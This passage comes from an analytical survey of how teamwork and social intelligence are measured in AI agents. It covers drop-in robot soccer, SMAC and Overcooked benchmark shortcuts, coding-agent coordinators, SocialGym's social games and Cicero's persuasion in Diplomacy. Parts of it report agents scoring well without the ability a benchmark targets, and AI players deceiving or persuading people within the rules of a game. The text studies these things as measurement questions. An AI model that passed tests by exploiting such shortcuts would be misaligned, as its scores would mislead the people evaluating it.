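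The size of the correction depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. HfutEngine3D's skillAGD lies between those of two calibration agents, at −0.278 and −1.456, whose offsets are −0.149 and −1.019. Its own offset, −1.100, is larger in magnitude than either because the fitted polynomial dips between the two points. A straight line between them would give an offset of about −0.77 and a corrected score of about −0.12. If straight lines joined all the calibration points, HfutEngine3D would rank fifth instead of eighth. It would still lose its high score after correction, but the choice of curve affects whether it is rated a poor teammate or an average one.

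The corrected scores still correlate strongly with skill. Across the ten entrants, the rank correlation with skillAGD is 0.90 for the raw drop-in results, −0.43 for teamworkAGD and 0.81 for the corrected scores (0.61 with straight lines). This is weak discriminant evidence for a measure meant to isolate teamwork from skill. Perhaps the developers of skilled players also wrote better teammates, but the correction may also have been too large.

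### What the subtraction assumes

The calculation treats a game between two teams of copies as a test of individual skill, but the game also tests how well the copies work together, as MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge. If developers improve the passing among their own players, and the team's average lead rises by one goal but the players do no better among strangers, then with five agents per side, skillAGD rises by 0.2 and teamworkAGD falls by 0.2. Better teamwork with familiar partners therefore lowers the teamwork score. FUT-K came second in the main competition in 2015 but had the lowest uncorrected score, so it may have been poor with strangers or unusually good with copies of itself.

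The method also assumes that skills add up, but the bias towards weak players shows that they don't. The calibration agents correct for this on average, but they differ only in walking speed, while entrants also differ in how far they kick and how fast they stand up. A player that walks slowly but kicks well could have the same skillAGD as a slow calibration agent but need a different offset.

Within these limits, the method improves on the raw results. It identified the planted bad teammates, and the calibration agents exposed a bias that would otherwise have made the weakest entrant look like the best teammate. The method works best for comparing agents of similar skill, because the correction then matters least. If two agents have exactly the same skill, a tester can compare their drop-in results directly, without the subtraction.

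### Measuring coordination during play

A tester can avoid subtraction by recording how the players coordinate, as the ISIS experiment did with time to agreement. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used several such measures on agents trained at DeepMind. The agents controlled simulated humanoids with 56 movable joints in two-against-two matches. They learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally played whole matches for about six weeks.

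One measure, division of labour, is the share of time that exactly one player on a team is within two metres of the ball. During the first day of match training, the agents became faster and won the ball more often, but their division of labour got worse because both teammates chased the ball. Later it rose above 0.85, as one player went for the ball and the other often ran upfield. The early drop, at a time when athletic skill was improving, is good evidence that division of labour isn't just another measure of that skill.

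Liu and colleagues also tested whether the agents took account of one another. They moved one object on the field, such as the ball or a teammate, and measured how much this changed the probabilities of an agent's next actions. In a separate five-second task, they placed a player with the ball deep in its own half and a teammate on one wing, and recorded whether the player kicked towards that wing.

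| Measure | Early in training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of the ball compared with the teammate | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times |
| Influence of the ball compared with an opponent | 700 times as large | 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's wing | Less than 50% | 60% |

These changes all suggest more coordination, but some are modest. A player that ignored its teammate would choose the correct wing about half the time, so 60% is only slightly better. The influence measure is a form of Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's action dependency, so avoiding collisions with a teammate also raises it. Passing statistics still depend partly on kicking. Each team consisted of two copies of the same agent, so the results don't show how the agents would cooperate with unfamiliar teammates.

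Liu and colleagues also trained agents with extra rewards for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out over the field. These agents generally played worse than agents trained without them, and most of their behaviour statistics hardly changed. A behaviour that indicates good teamwork is therefore not necessarily a good one to reward in training.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Real-Time Decision-Making in Robotic Soccer for Virtual Environments* (2025) reports goals, ball control and passing accuracy in simulated four-against-four matches. The last two depend on both teamwork and skill at handling the ball. The controller in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) cannot yet coordinate with teammates or respond to opponents, so it could serve as a baseline for what a real robot achieves through individual skill alone.

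*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) has a better way to subtract individual skill, though it studies pairs of predators hunting prey on a grid rather than soccer. The researchers count how many more captures a trained pair makes than two random predators. They then subtract the gain over the same baseline when each member hunts with a random partner. The result is zero for two hunters that work independently. It would also be zero for the two agents in separate mazes, which wrongly get a positive score on Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's measure of cooperative anticipation. Unlike teamworkAGD, this method doesn't count cooperation between copies as individual skill.

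Atif and colleagues accept this difference as proof of coordination only if the predators also catch prey together, or surround it from opposite sides, more often than random predators do. Another of their measures, the statistical dependence between the two predators' moves, did not work as planned, because it rises whenever both react to the same situation, even if neither responds to the other. Two soccer players who both run after the ball would raise it too.

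Researchers would need a different baseline to use the method in humanoid soccer. A robot that moved its joints at random would fall over, so the comparison would mostly show the value of having a teammate that can stand. A more useful baseline would be a teammate that walks and kicks as well as the others but ignores them.

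## Multi-agent tests that can be passed without coordinating

The methods for isolating teamwork in soccer work only if the game requires teamwork. But agents can share a reward in a task that requires almost no teamwork, as in Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's two separate mazes. Researchers have found this problem in two of the most popular benchmarks for cooperative AI, which use the video games StarCraft II and Overcooked. This is an extreme case of what Messick calls irrelevant easiness, because agents can score highly without the ability the testers want to measure.

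### Winning StarCraft battles by the clock

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark of the same name (SMAC) that tests teams of agents in battles from StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, such as a soldier, sees only its surroundings and can't send messages. The team wins by destroying the enemy army.

Good play appears to require close cooperation. Units do better if they all attack one enemy until it dies and then move on to the next. In the corridor scenario, six units have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemies can't surround them.

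*SMACv2* (Ellis, Moalla and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents need to see the battle at all. It trained agents that received only their own identity number and the number of steps since the battle began. The game still ruled out impossible actions, such as attacking an enemy out of range, so these agents had some indirect information about the battle.

In four scenarios, the blind agents won as often as sighted agents trained with the same method, MAPPO. This is a high standard, because sighted agents by then won almost every battle in most scenarios. In some larger battles, such as 27 marines against 30, the sighted agents did clearly better, but the blind ones still had high win rates. Ellis and colleagues also tried a second method, QMIX, and found only four scenarios, including corridor, in which blind agents could not learn to play well with either method.

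A fixed sequence of actions can win because every battle in a scenario starts with the same units in the same places. The enemies are also predictable. *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing the difficulty level of the game's AI in three scenarios, and then removing the AI player entirely, made no difference to how the enemy units behaved. They were following a single scripted order to advance to a certain point and attack, so the agents had no opposing strategy to anticipate.

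The blind agents may still have been well coordinated, since a memorised sequence can include several units attacking the same enemy at the right moment. But any such coordination came from training, much as the rule "attack on the right" comes from developers. A high win rate in these scenarios is therefore no evidence that agents can perceive what their teammates are doing and respond to it.

### Agents that learn independently

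Many learning methods for SMAC use information about the whole team during training, on the assumption that coordination is hard to learn otherwise. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested a simpler method, IPPO, in which each agent learns from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment. The paper compared IPPO's median win rates with published results for MAPPO, which also uses the full state of the battle during training.

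| Scenario | Independent learning (IPPO) | Learning with the full state (MAPPO) |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80% | 0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |

MAPPO's zero probably reflects an early version of the method, since Ellis and colleagues report that it later did well in every scenario. IPPO's success is more informative. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that the battles let agents break a difficult simultaneous decision into a series of easier ones.

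This is weaker evidence against SMAC than the blind agents' victories. Independent learners can see nearby teammates and may learn to respond to them. All three scenarios in the table are among the four where blind agents failed, so agents there apparently needed to watch the battle. The learners also shared one neural network, so each learner's teammates followed the same rules it did.

### What SMACv2 changed

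Ellis and colleagues' new version, SMACv2, randomises the types of units and their starting positions, and gives each type its own sight and attack range. Blind agents could not learn to play well in any of the new scenarios, so the changes stopped agents from winning with a memorised sequence of actions.

However, an agent may need to see the battlefield for reasons unrelated to its teammates, such as finding the enemy. Ellis and colleagues note that in the original SMAC, units could manage without communication by moving forward and attacking any enemy they saw. *Local Advantage Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had also found that a different kind of independent learner did no better when it could see the whole battlefield, which suggests that the hidden information mattered little.

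Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first unit to spot an enemy can see it, even when its teammates are close to that enemy. Teams nearly solved some of these scenarios when every unit could see normally, but did poorly under the new rule. This shows that the hidden information matters, but it doesn't show that the agents could have obtained it from one another.

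Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including a reimplementation of SMAC. They trained agents with and without memory, and memory improved the score in only 16 scenarios. They also measured whether an agent's observations and past actions help to predict a teammate's next action when the teammate's own history is already known. They did in six of the nine original SMAC maps and two of the three new ones, which is the same proportion. The redesign may therefore not have made information about teammates more important, though three maps are too few to be sure.

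These percentages are probably too high. Tessera and colleagues counted a scenario as positive if the measure exceeded its average on shuffled data for any agent under any of their training methods, which would often happen by chance. The measure also describes what the trained agents did, not what the task required, so the results might differ with better agents.

### Overcooked and unfamiliar kitchens

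In the Overcooked benchmark, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the dish. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Researchers often use the benchmark to test whether an agent can cooperate with a partner it has never met.

Researchers usually train an agent in self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. The pair can then settle on arbitrary habits, such as always leaving plates on the same counter. These habits work well between copies, so a high self-play score doesn't show that the agent could adapt to other partners. In cross-play, researchers pair agents from separate training runs, whose habits may differ. A large drop in score from self-play to cross-play looks like a failure of coordination.

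*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible causes for such a drop: training may have produced a poor agent, the partners may have incompatible conventions, or the new partner may create situations the agent has never seen. Only incompatible conventions are a true coordination problem.

Gessler and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of many numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, Bob can work out the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, so the two don't need to agree on anything. But when the researchers trained ten pairs in self-play, the agents playing Bob got used to their own partner's choice of button and failed with other partners. An agent trained to play Bob with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with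 all of those partners.

To find out whether Overcooked had the same problem, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with extra starting positions taken from cross-play games between the agents. Each agent in the second group still trained only with copies of itself, but it also encountered situations that other partners create.

| Layout | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Extra positions: self-play | Extra positions: cross-play |
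|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two layouts, strangers worked together almost perfectly even after the usual training, probably because there are few good strategies. In the other three, the extra positions greatly improved cross-play. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked mainly tests familiarity with game states and is unsuitable for measuring coordination with strangers.

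This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the drop almost disappears. Neither cook can make a soup alone in this layout, so a task can require two agents to help each other without requiring them to work out a stranger's conventions. The conclusion is less certain for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where cross-play scores are still about a quarter lower than self-play scores, and incompatible conventions could explain some of that difference. The extra positions came from games with the same partners the agents later met in the test, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would prepare them for other partners, such as people.

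### A version that requires information from the partner

OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see, randomises the recipe and shows it to only one of them. The other has to find out what to cook. In Grounded Coordination layouts, the informed cook can press a button to reveal the recipe, giving up some reward to do so. Test-Time Protocol layouts have no button, but the pair learns whether each delivery was correct and can use this to agree on a signal. In Demo Cook layouts, the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner uses.

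In the new version of Overcooked, familiarity with more game states was no longer enough. In their audit, Tessera and colleagues found that information about the teammate helped predict actions in one of the five original layouts but in nine of the eleven new ones. This suggests that Overcooked's redesign worked better than SMAC's.

The new layouts have since become much easier for the best AI models. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules and up to two hours to write a program for playing both cooks. The models could test and revise their programs, and Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program with. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs, which had been isolated from each other. The table compares Claude Fable 5.1's programs with Gessler and colleagues' agents. Each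 cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries and button presses lose points.

| Layout | Usual training | Extra positions | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 174 / 172 |
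| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 212 / 203 |

A high cross-play score could mean that the programs adapt to their partners, or that one model keeps writing similar programs. Chirra and colleagues found some evidence for adaptation in the code, where some programs detect when a partner departs from a convention and then establish a new one. Programs written by different models also cooperated well, although those models may have learned to write similar programs from similar training data.

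Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, yet its programs beat all the earlier methods in cross-play. The models also did well on two new layouts.

### When helping is optional

Even with an unfamiliar partner, an agent may score well without much cooperation if one of the two can do all the work. In Counter Circuit, one cook can make and deliver soups while the other stands idle. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired AI agents with people and with models of people, and counted how often one cook's action enabled a later action by the other. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other puts it in the soup. They didn't count handing an object back and forth. The teams often scored well with little of this interdependence. People can also compensate for a partner that doesn't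 help, so a human–AI team's score may largely reflect the human's ability.

A tester can rule out this possibility by proving that a task requires help. Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts did this in *Certifying cooperation* (2026) for a game in which agents of different colours must all reach an exit. A laser kills any agent that enters its beam, except one of the same colour, which can block the beam for the others. They translated each layout into a logical formula and had a solver check whether the team could win within a time limit without anyone blocking a laser for a teammate.

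They then trained agents with five learning methods and tested them on new layouts. The whole team reached the exits in up to 78.8% of trials when it could win without help, but in at most 0.4% when help was necessary. Even when help was necessary, the average share of agents that got out was as high as 29%. A score that gives credit for each agent that gets out would therefore reward teams that almost never complete the task.

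The near-zero result doesn't prove that the agents couldn't cooperate. Blocking a laser earns no reward in itself, so they may rarely have discovered during training that it was useful. Success wouldn't prove that an agent understands its teammates' needs either, since a red agent might just learn to stand in every red beam.

Agents with similar final scores can also differ in how well they coordinate. In an experiment in *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026), agents choose among tasks spread over a grid. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest one gets it and the others lose a turn. In 121 comparisons, two learning methods had average scores within 1% of each other. In 38 of these, agents trained with one method lost at least twice as many turns as those trained with the other. Penalising such conflicts over tasks during training reduced them by 4–22%, depending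 on the method, but changed the score by less than 0.4%.

Counting conflicts isn't enough to measure coordination either. In a simulated warehouse, one team of robots had far fewer blocked movements than another, largely because it did very little. It made only 0.12 deliveries per trial, compared with the other team's 2.7.

### Four checks for other tests

Testers can run the same kinds of checks on any multi-agent test by changing what an agent knows about the others or how the others behave.

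| Check | If the score doesn't drop | If the score drops |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the other agents | The agent doesn't need to perceive them during play, but may have learned a coordinated routine in training. | The agent used the information, perhaps only to avoid collisions. |
| Replace partners with fixed scripts | The agent doesn't need partners that respond to it. | Their responses may matter, or the script may play badly. |
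| Remove communication | The messages were unnecessary, or the agents can signal in other ways. | The messages were useful, perhaps only as reports about the environment. |
| Swap partners | The agent can work with these partners, or the task needs little coordination. | The partners may have incompatible conventions, create unfamiliar situations or be less skilled. |

A tester can also hide the other agents from the agent being tested. This resembles the measurement of action dependency, but it changes what the agent sees instead of who is present. The tester should hide only the other agents. Ellis and colleagues' blind agents also lost sight of their own health and position, so their failures don't show that they needed to see teammates. The tester should then retrain the agent without the hidden information, because otherwise a drop in performance may only reflect unfamiliar input.

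Hiding one detail at a time can be misleading. In one SMAC scenario, Ellis and colleagues tested how well a network could predict a trained team's estimates of its future reward. Hiding only the teammates' last actions, or only all other information about the teammates, made little difference, but hiding both made the predictions much worse because either could substitute for the other.

**Fixed scripts.** A script should play about as well as the partner it replaces. It could be a recording of the partner's moves from an earlier game, which keeps the partner's skill but can't respond to the agent. This works only if the new game develops similarly. Otherwise, the recorded partner may try to fetch a plate from an empty counter, and the score will fall even if the agent never relied on its partner to understand it.

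**Communication.** Agents without a message channel can still signal through their actions. In OvercookedV2, agents trained in self-play learned to communicate the recipe by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. Conversely, a task can require messages without requiring much social ability. In Speaker-Listener, one of the tasks that Tessera and colleagues audited, a stationary agent sees the goal and has to tell the other agent where to go. The listener would have to guess without messages, but the speaker only needs a fixed signal for each goal.

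One check is to swap an agent's partners, as drop-in soccer and Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games, both do. To judge whether a low score is due to a weak partner, the tester needs to know how well that partner does with copies of itself.

Chirra and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another hints. Agents trained with one method averaged 24.48 out of 25 in self-play and 24.43 with partners from separate runs of the same method. They averaged only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. The bot scores 21.05 with copies of itself, so its general weakness can't explain the drop. High scores in self-play, or with partners trained the same way, therefore don't guarantee success with other partners.

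Knowing the partner's conventions can prevent much of such a drop. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 with the same bot, and 20.25 when the model read a description of the bot's conventions before writing the programs. The second score was higher because the model had better information, not because it was better at working out what a stranger means.

An agent's cross-play score also depends on its goal in training. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximise the self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The more capable models did better in cross-play when asked for programs that would work with independently written partners. A poor cross-play score may therefore mean only that the agent's developers never asked it to work with unfamiliar partners.

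## Social games for language models

Language models play social games by reading and writing text, so motor skills such as walking and kicking don't affect their scores. But the scores still depend on other abilities besides social intelligence.

### What a text game demands besides social ability

A model first has to understand the rules and reply in the format the software expects. In Liar's Dice, where players bid on dice they can't all see, it also needs arithmetic. In Werewolves, where villagers try to find the werewolves among them, it has to remember who accused whom. In Chameleon, players give clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know, and a player needs some knowledge of rugby to give a subtle clue to "rugby". General reasoning helps in most of these games, as it would in a logic puzzle. Fluent prose may also win over other players or a judge, whatever its content.

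*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) measured how often language models gave faulty replies in 22 social games. The software couldn't use 0.6% of GPT-5-mini's replies as written, compared with 11.1% of those from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model tested. Most of the faulty replies came from Bohnanza, a card-trading game, but the smallest models also made the most errors in the other games. A model could lose a die or a vote because of a faulty reply, so poor formatting lowered scores that were meant to reflect social skill.

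A model's score also depends on whether it knows a good strategy for the particular game. When GPT-5-mini played Werewolves against itself, the werewolves won 37% of games. They won 67% with strategy notes that GPT-5-mini had written from the records of ten earlier games, but only 18% with notes it had written from the rules alone.

### SocialGym's games and ratings

SocialGym's games fall into five families. He et al. also tested a player that chose its moves at random. The last column shows how many points the median model was ahead of this player on Elo, a rating scale borrowed from chess.

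| Family | Games | Lead over random play |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix games | Rock-Paper-Scissors, Chicken, Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma, Minority Game, Battle of the Sexes | 10 |
| Economic games | Public Goods, Centipede, Bargaining, Bohnanza | 99 |
| Bluffing games | Liar's Dice, Skull, Coup, Sheriff of Nottingham | 32 |
| Hidden-role games | Chameleon, Insider, Spyfall, Undercover, Resistance, Werewolves | 205 |
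| Social strategy | Survivor, Dead Last | 121 |

In SocialGym, the rules of each game determine who wins, so a model can't win by impressing a judge with fluent prose, although such prose may still sway the other players. Many other tests of social skill use a language model as the judge, and these judges tend to favour long answers.

Ten models took part, three from OpenAI and seven smaller open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. All were well behind the best models of 2026. Each model played every game in every role against the other nine, for a total of 4,588 games. This averages results over line-ups, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition requires.

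The overall rating covers only the 18 competitive games. GPT-5-mini came first with 1122 points and Qwen3-1.7B last with 922, a gap that corresponds to GPT-5-mini winning about 76% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B. For the other four games, which test cooperation and coordination, He and colleagues report how often a model scored more than another player, so a model gets no credit for helping everyone equally.

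Luck had little effect on the overall ranking, since a random fifth of the games gave almost the same order (rank correlation 0.94). It is harder to tell which abilities produced that order.

### Contamination or overlap?

He and colleagues compared the ratings with scores on four tests. Two test knowledge and reasoning: MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions from many subjects, and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. The other two, ToMBench and FANToM, test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or intend. They contain multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story or conversation know and believe. The table shows the rank correlations across the ten models.

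| SocialGym rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matrix games | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

The correlations of about 0.8 in the first row may mean that general ability contaminates the hidden-role ratings, since science exam questions have nothing to do with other players. But the abilities may also really overlap. Finding a liar takes reasoning, so even a perfect test of that skill should correlate with a reasoning test. Convergent and discriminant evidence requires only that the ratings agree more with other measures of social ability than with the science exams, as they do here.

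But the difference is small and uncertain. With ten models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.81, and 0.62 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90. Half of the difference comes from one model, Qwen3-4B, which ranks fourth on MMLU-Pro but seventh in the hidden-role games and eighth on ToMBench. The ten models also come from only three developers, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated models would.

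The theory-of-mind tests may partly measure other abilities too, because answering their questions takes careful reading and general reasoning. In He and colleagues' scores, ToMBench has a rank correlation of 0.83 with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but only 0.73 with FANToM, another theory-of-mind test. FANToM's correlation with MMLU-Pro is lower, at 0.58, so agreement with FANToM is better evidence of social ability than agreement with ToMBench.

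Controlling for MMLU-Pro scores gives a rough check on whether these correlations reflect more than general knowledge. The hidden-role ratings still correlate at 0.71 with ToMBench and 0.83 with FANToM, which suggests that the tests measure some of the same abilities and that contamination alone doesn't explain the correlations. However, MMLU-Pro doesn't capture all of general ability, and the estimates again come from ten models.

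The economic ratings hardly correlate with the knowledge tests. This could mean that they are a purer measure of social ability, or that they measure nothing consistently. They cover only two games, Bargaining and Bohnanza, which clearly separated GPT-5-mini from the other nine models but did not clearly separate those nine from one another. The ratings also correlate only weakly with the theory-of-mind tests, so there is little convergent evidence that these games measure social ability.

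Bargaining scores also depend on how a model interprets its goal. In one game, two players repeatedly divide ten tokens, both get nothing if they disagree, and the one with more tokens at the end wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. GPT-5-mini may have understood its opponents but played more to collect tokens than to finish ahead of them.

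### How the last-ranked model won three games

Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game. He et al. take this as a sign that each game tests a different ability, but their records suggest the model's first-place rankings had little to do with social ability.

In Sheriff, merchants carry bags past a sheriff, who can inspect them or accept a bribe. Bags with a bribe held contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bribed bags and usually took the money, which let smugglers gain more gold than it did. Qwen3-1.7B followed a much better policy and inspected 84% of them. But it also inspected 79% of the bags without a bribe, so it barely treated a bribe as evidence, and inspecting nearly every bag happened to suit the scoring.

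In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word. One player, the Insider, already knows the word and has to help the others without being noticed. Qwen3-1.7B's questions rarely got a "yes", so the Insider usually had to name the word itself, which made the Insider easier to identify. In games where someone found the word, Qwen3-1.7B's team caught the Insider 76% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini's team.

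In the Minority Game, players win by choosing the less popular of two actions. If the other players choose at random, no strategy can do much better than chance, so finishing first in such a game is weak evidence of any ability.

### Different roles and kept secrets

Comparing a model's two roles in the same game gives better evidence of separate abilities, because the model has the same general knowledge in both. In Resistance, some players are secretly Spies who sabotage missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating when playing against the Spies (1296) but ranked near the middle as a Spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B also ranked near the middle as a Spy (1050) but had the lowest rating against the Spies (603). If both roles depended on one general ability to the same extent, the models would rank in about the same order in each.

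Even this may not reflect skill at detecting deception. When playing against the Spies, Qwen2.5-3B approved only 7% of proposed teams without a Spy and 22% of those with one. It rejected most teams of both kinds, so it may have misunderstood the vote.

SocialGym also measured secret keeping directly, by counting how often a model's players kept the secret word out of their clues in Chameleon and avoided naming the secret location in Spyfall. The two measures correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA. This gap is wider than the one for the hidden-role ratings, so it is SocialGym's best evidence of a social ability distinct from general knowledge.

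The measure has limits, though. Qwen3-1.7B's players gave away the secret word in their clues in every Chameleon game, possibly because they didn't understand the task. GPT-4o's players never used the word as a clue, but they named it in the later discussion in 96% of games, usually while explaining why other players' clues fitted it. Their prompt didn't include a warning that the Chameleon could read the discussion. How well GPT-4o appears to keep secrets therefore depends on whether a tester counts the discussion as well as the clues.

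The way an outside test is scored can also hide its relationship to a game. Secret keeping in Spyfall correlated at only 0.09 with scores on ConfAIde, a privacy test that counted any mention of a particular person's name as a leak. Two Gemma models often used the name while explaining how their proposed reply would protect that person. When He and colleagues scored only the proposed reply, the correlation rose to 0.73.

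### Removing the discussion

To find out how much talking matters, He and colleagues replayed Werewolves with the same deals and seats but no discussion. The werewolves' overall win rate rose from 56% to 73%, and the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villagers fell from 96% to 30%.

Without a discussion, the models also lost the chance to reason in writing before they voted, so the researchers ran a third version in which each model wrote its thoughts privately instead of speaking. GPT-5-mini's villagers still won only 22% of games, so the benefit of discussion came from what the players told one another.

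Much of this benefit may have come from reporting facts. One villager, the Seer, can secretly check other players' identities. Without discussion, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers, who could no longer learn what the Seer had found, fell from 53% accuracy to 40%, about what random voting would achieve. Using the Seer's information takes some social judgement, since a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer, but the experiment doesn't separate judging a speaker from remembering what the speaker reported.

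### Strategy and persuasion in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy makes it easier to separate talk from planning, because people play it both with and without messages. Seven players control European powers before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves, and they are free to break their promises.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced Cicero, an agent built at Meta, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It combines a language model with a planning system that infers other players' intentions. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Its high score could have been due to its negotiation, its planning or both.

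Agents that only submit moves have achieved superhuman performance in the version of the game without messages, according to *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024). That version removes negotiation, but it still combines planning with the social ability to anticipate other players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that silent players have to infer one another's intentions from moves on the board, and sometimes make moves just to signal their own.

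*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much Cicero's messages contributed to its results. The researchers ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three could send normal messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Players gained 0.2 more supply centres with the best kind of message than with random messages, a difference that could easily be chance. They gained 2.8 more centres when playing as France than as Russia.

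So Cicero could do well among copies of itself without meaningful conversation. The experiment doesn't show how much its messages helped against people. The researchers planned to test that with a version of Cicero limited to messages about moves.

The full version of Cicero played 24 games with people and won 20. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also held more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers.

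Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion separately from winning by recording each player's planned moves before the negotiation. Persuasion succeeded if the receiver made a move that the sender had suggested and the receiver had not originally planned. They also counted broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and then did something else.

| Sender and receiver | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
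|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero won more than other players but persuaded people only about half as often as other people did. Its strategic strength is unlikely to explain this, since a better planner should make more attractive suggestions. But the players knew a bot was present and became good at recognising it. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people, although it apparently broke fewer commitments. Distrust of bots may therefore explain part of Cicero's weakness in persuasion.

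The figures for broken commitments are also rough, because the researchers detected them with software and about half of the cases it flagged were false alarms. When the software flagged persuasion, it was correct 81% of the time.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests persuasion without requiring the persuader to play well. Each trial starts from the same position, in which every other power considers Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey has one round of negotiation to improve these relationships, and Mistral-Small always plays the other powers. Differences in planning, position or opponents therefore can't explain the results, but the test only measures how well a model persuades Mistral-Small.

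### Decrypto: a word game with few other demands

In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) tried to make a social game that is as easy as possible apart from the social reasoning. Players have to associate words, but they don't need to do mathematics, reason about space or read long texts.

Two teammates, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. Bob and an opponent, Eve, then separately guess the code, so Alice needs hints that are clear to Bob but obscure to Eve. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she sees all the earlier hints and codes. Alice and Bob lose after Bob's second wrong guess or Eve's second correct one, and win if they survive eight turns.

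Lupu and colleagues show mathematically why good play requires theory of mind. If Alice chooses hints u sensibly, the probability that Bob should give to a possible code m is proportional to

L(m | u)ᵃ × (1 − E(m | u))ᵇ

Here L is the probability of m if Bob takes the hints literally, and E is the probability that Eve guesses m. The exponents a and b reflect how carefully Alice chooses and how much a wrong guess by Bob or a correct one by Eve would matter. Suppose the hints fit two codes equally well, both exponents are 1, and Eve would guess the first code with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Bob has to consider what Alice thinks Eve will guess. If the first code were the real one, Alice would probably have avoided hints that let Eve guess it, so Bob should give the second code a probability of 80%.

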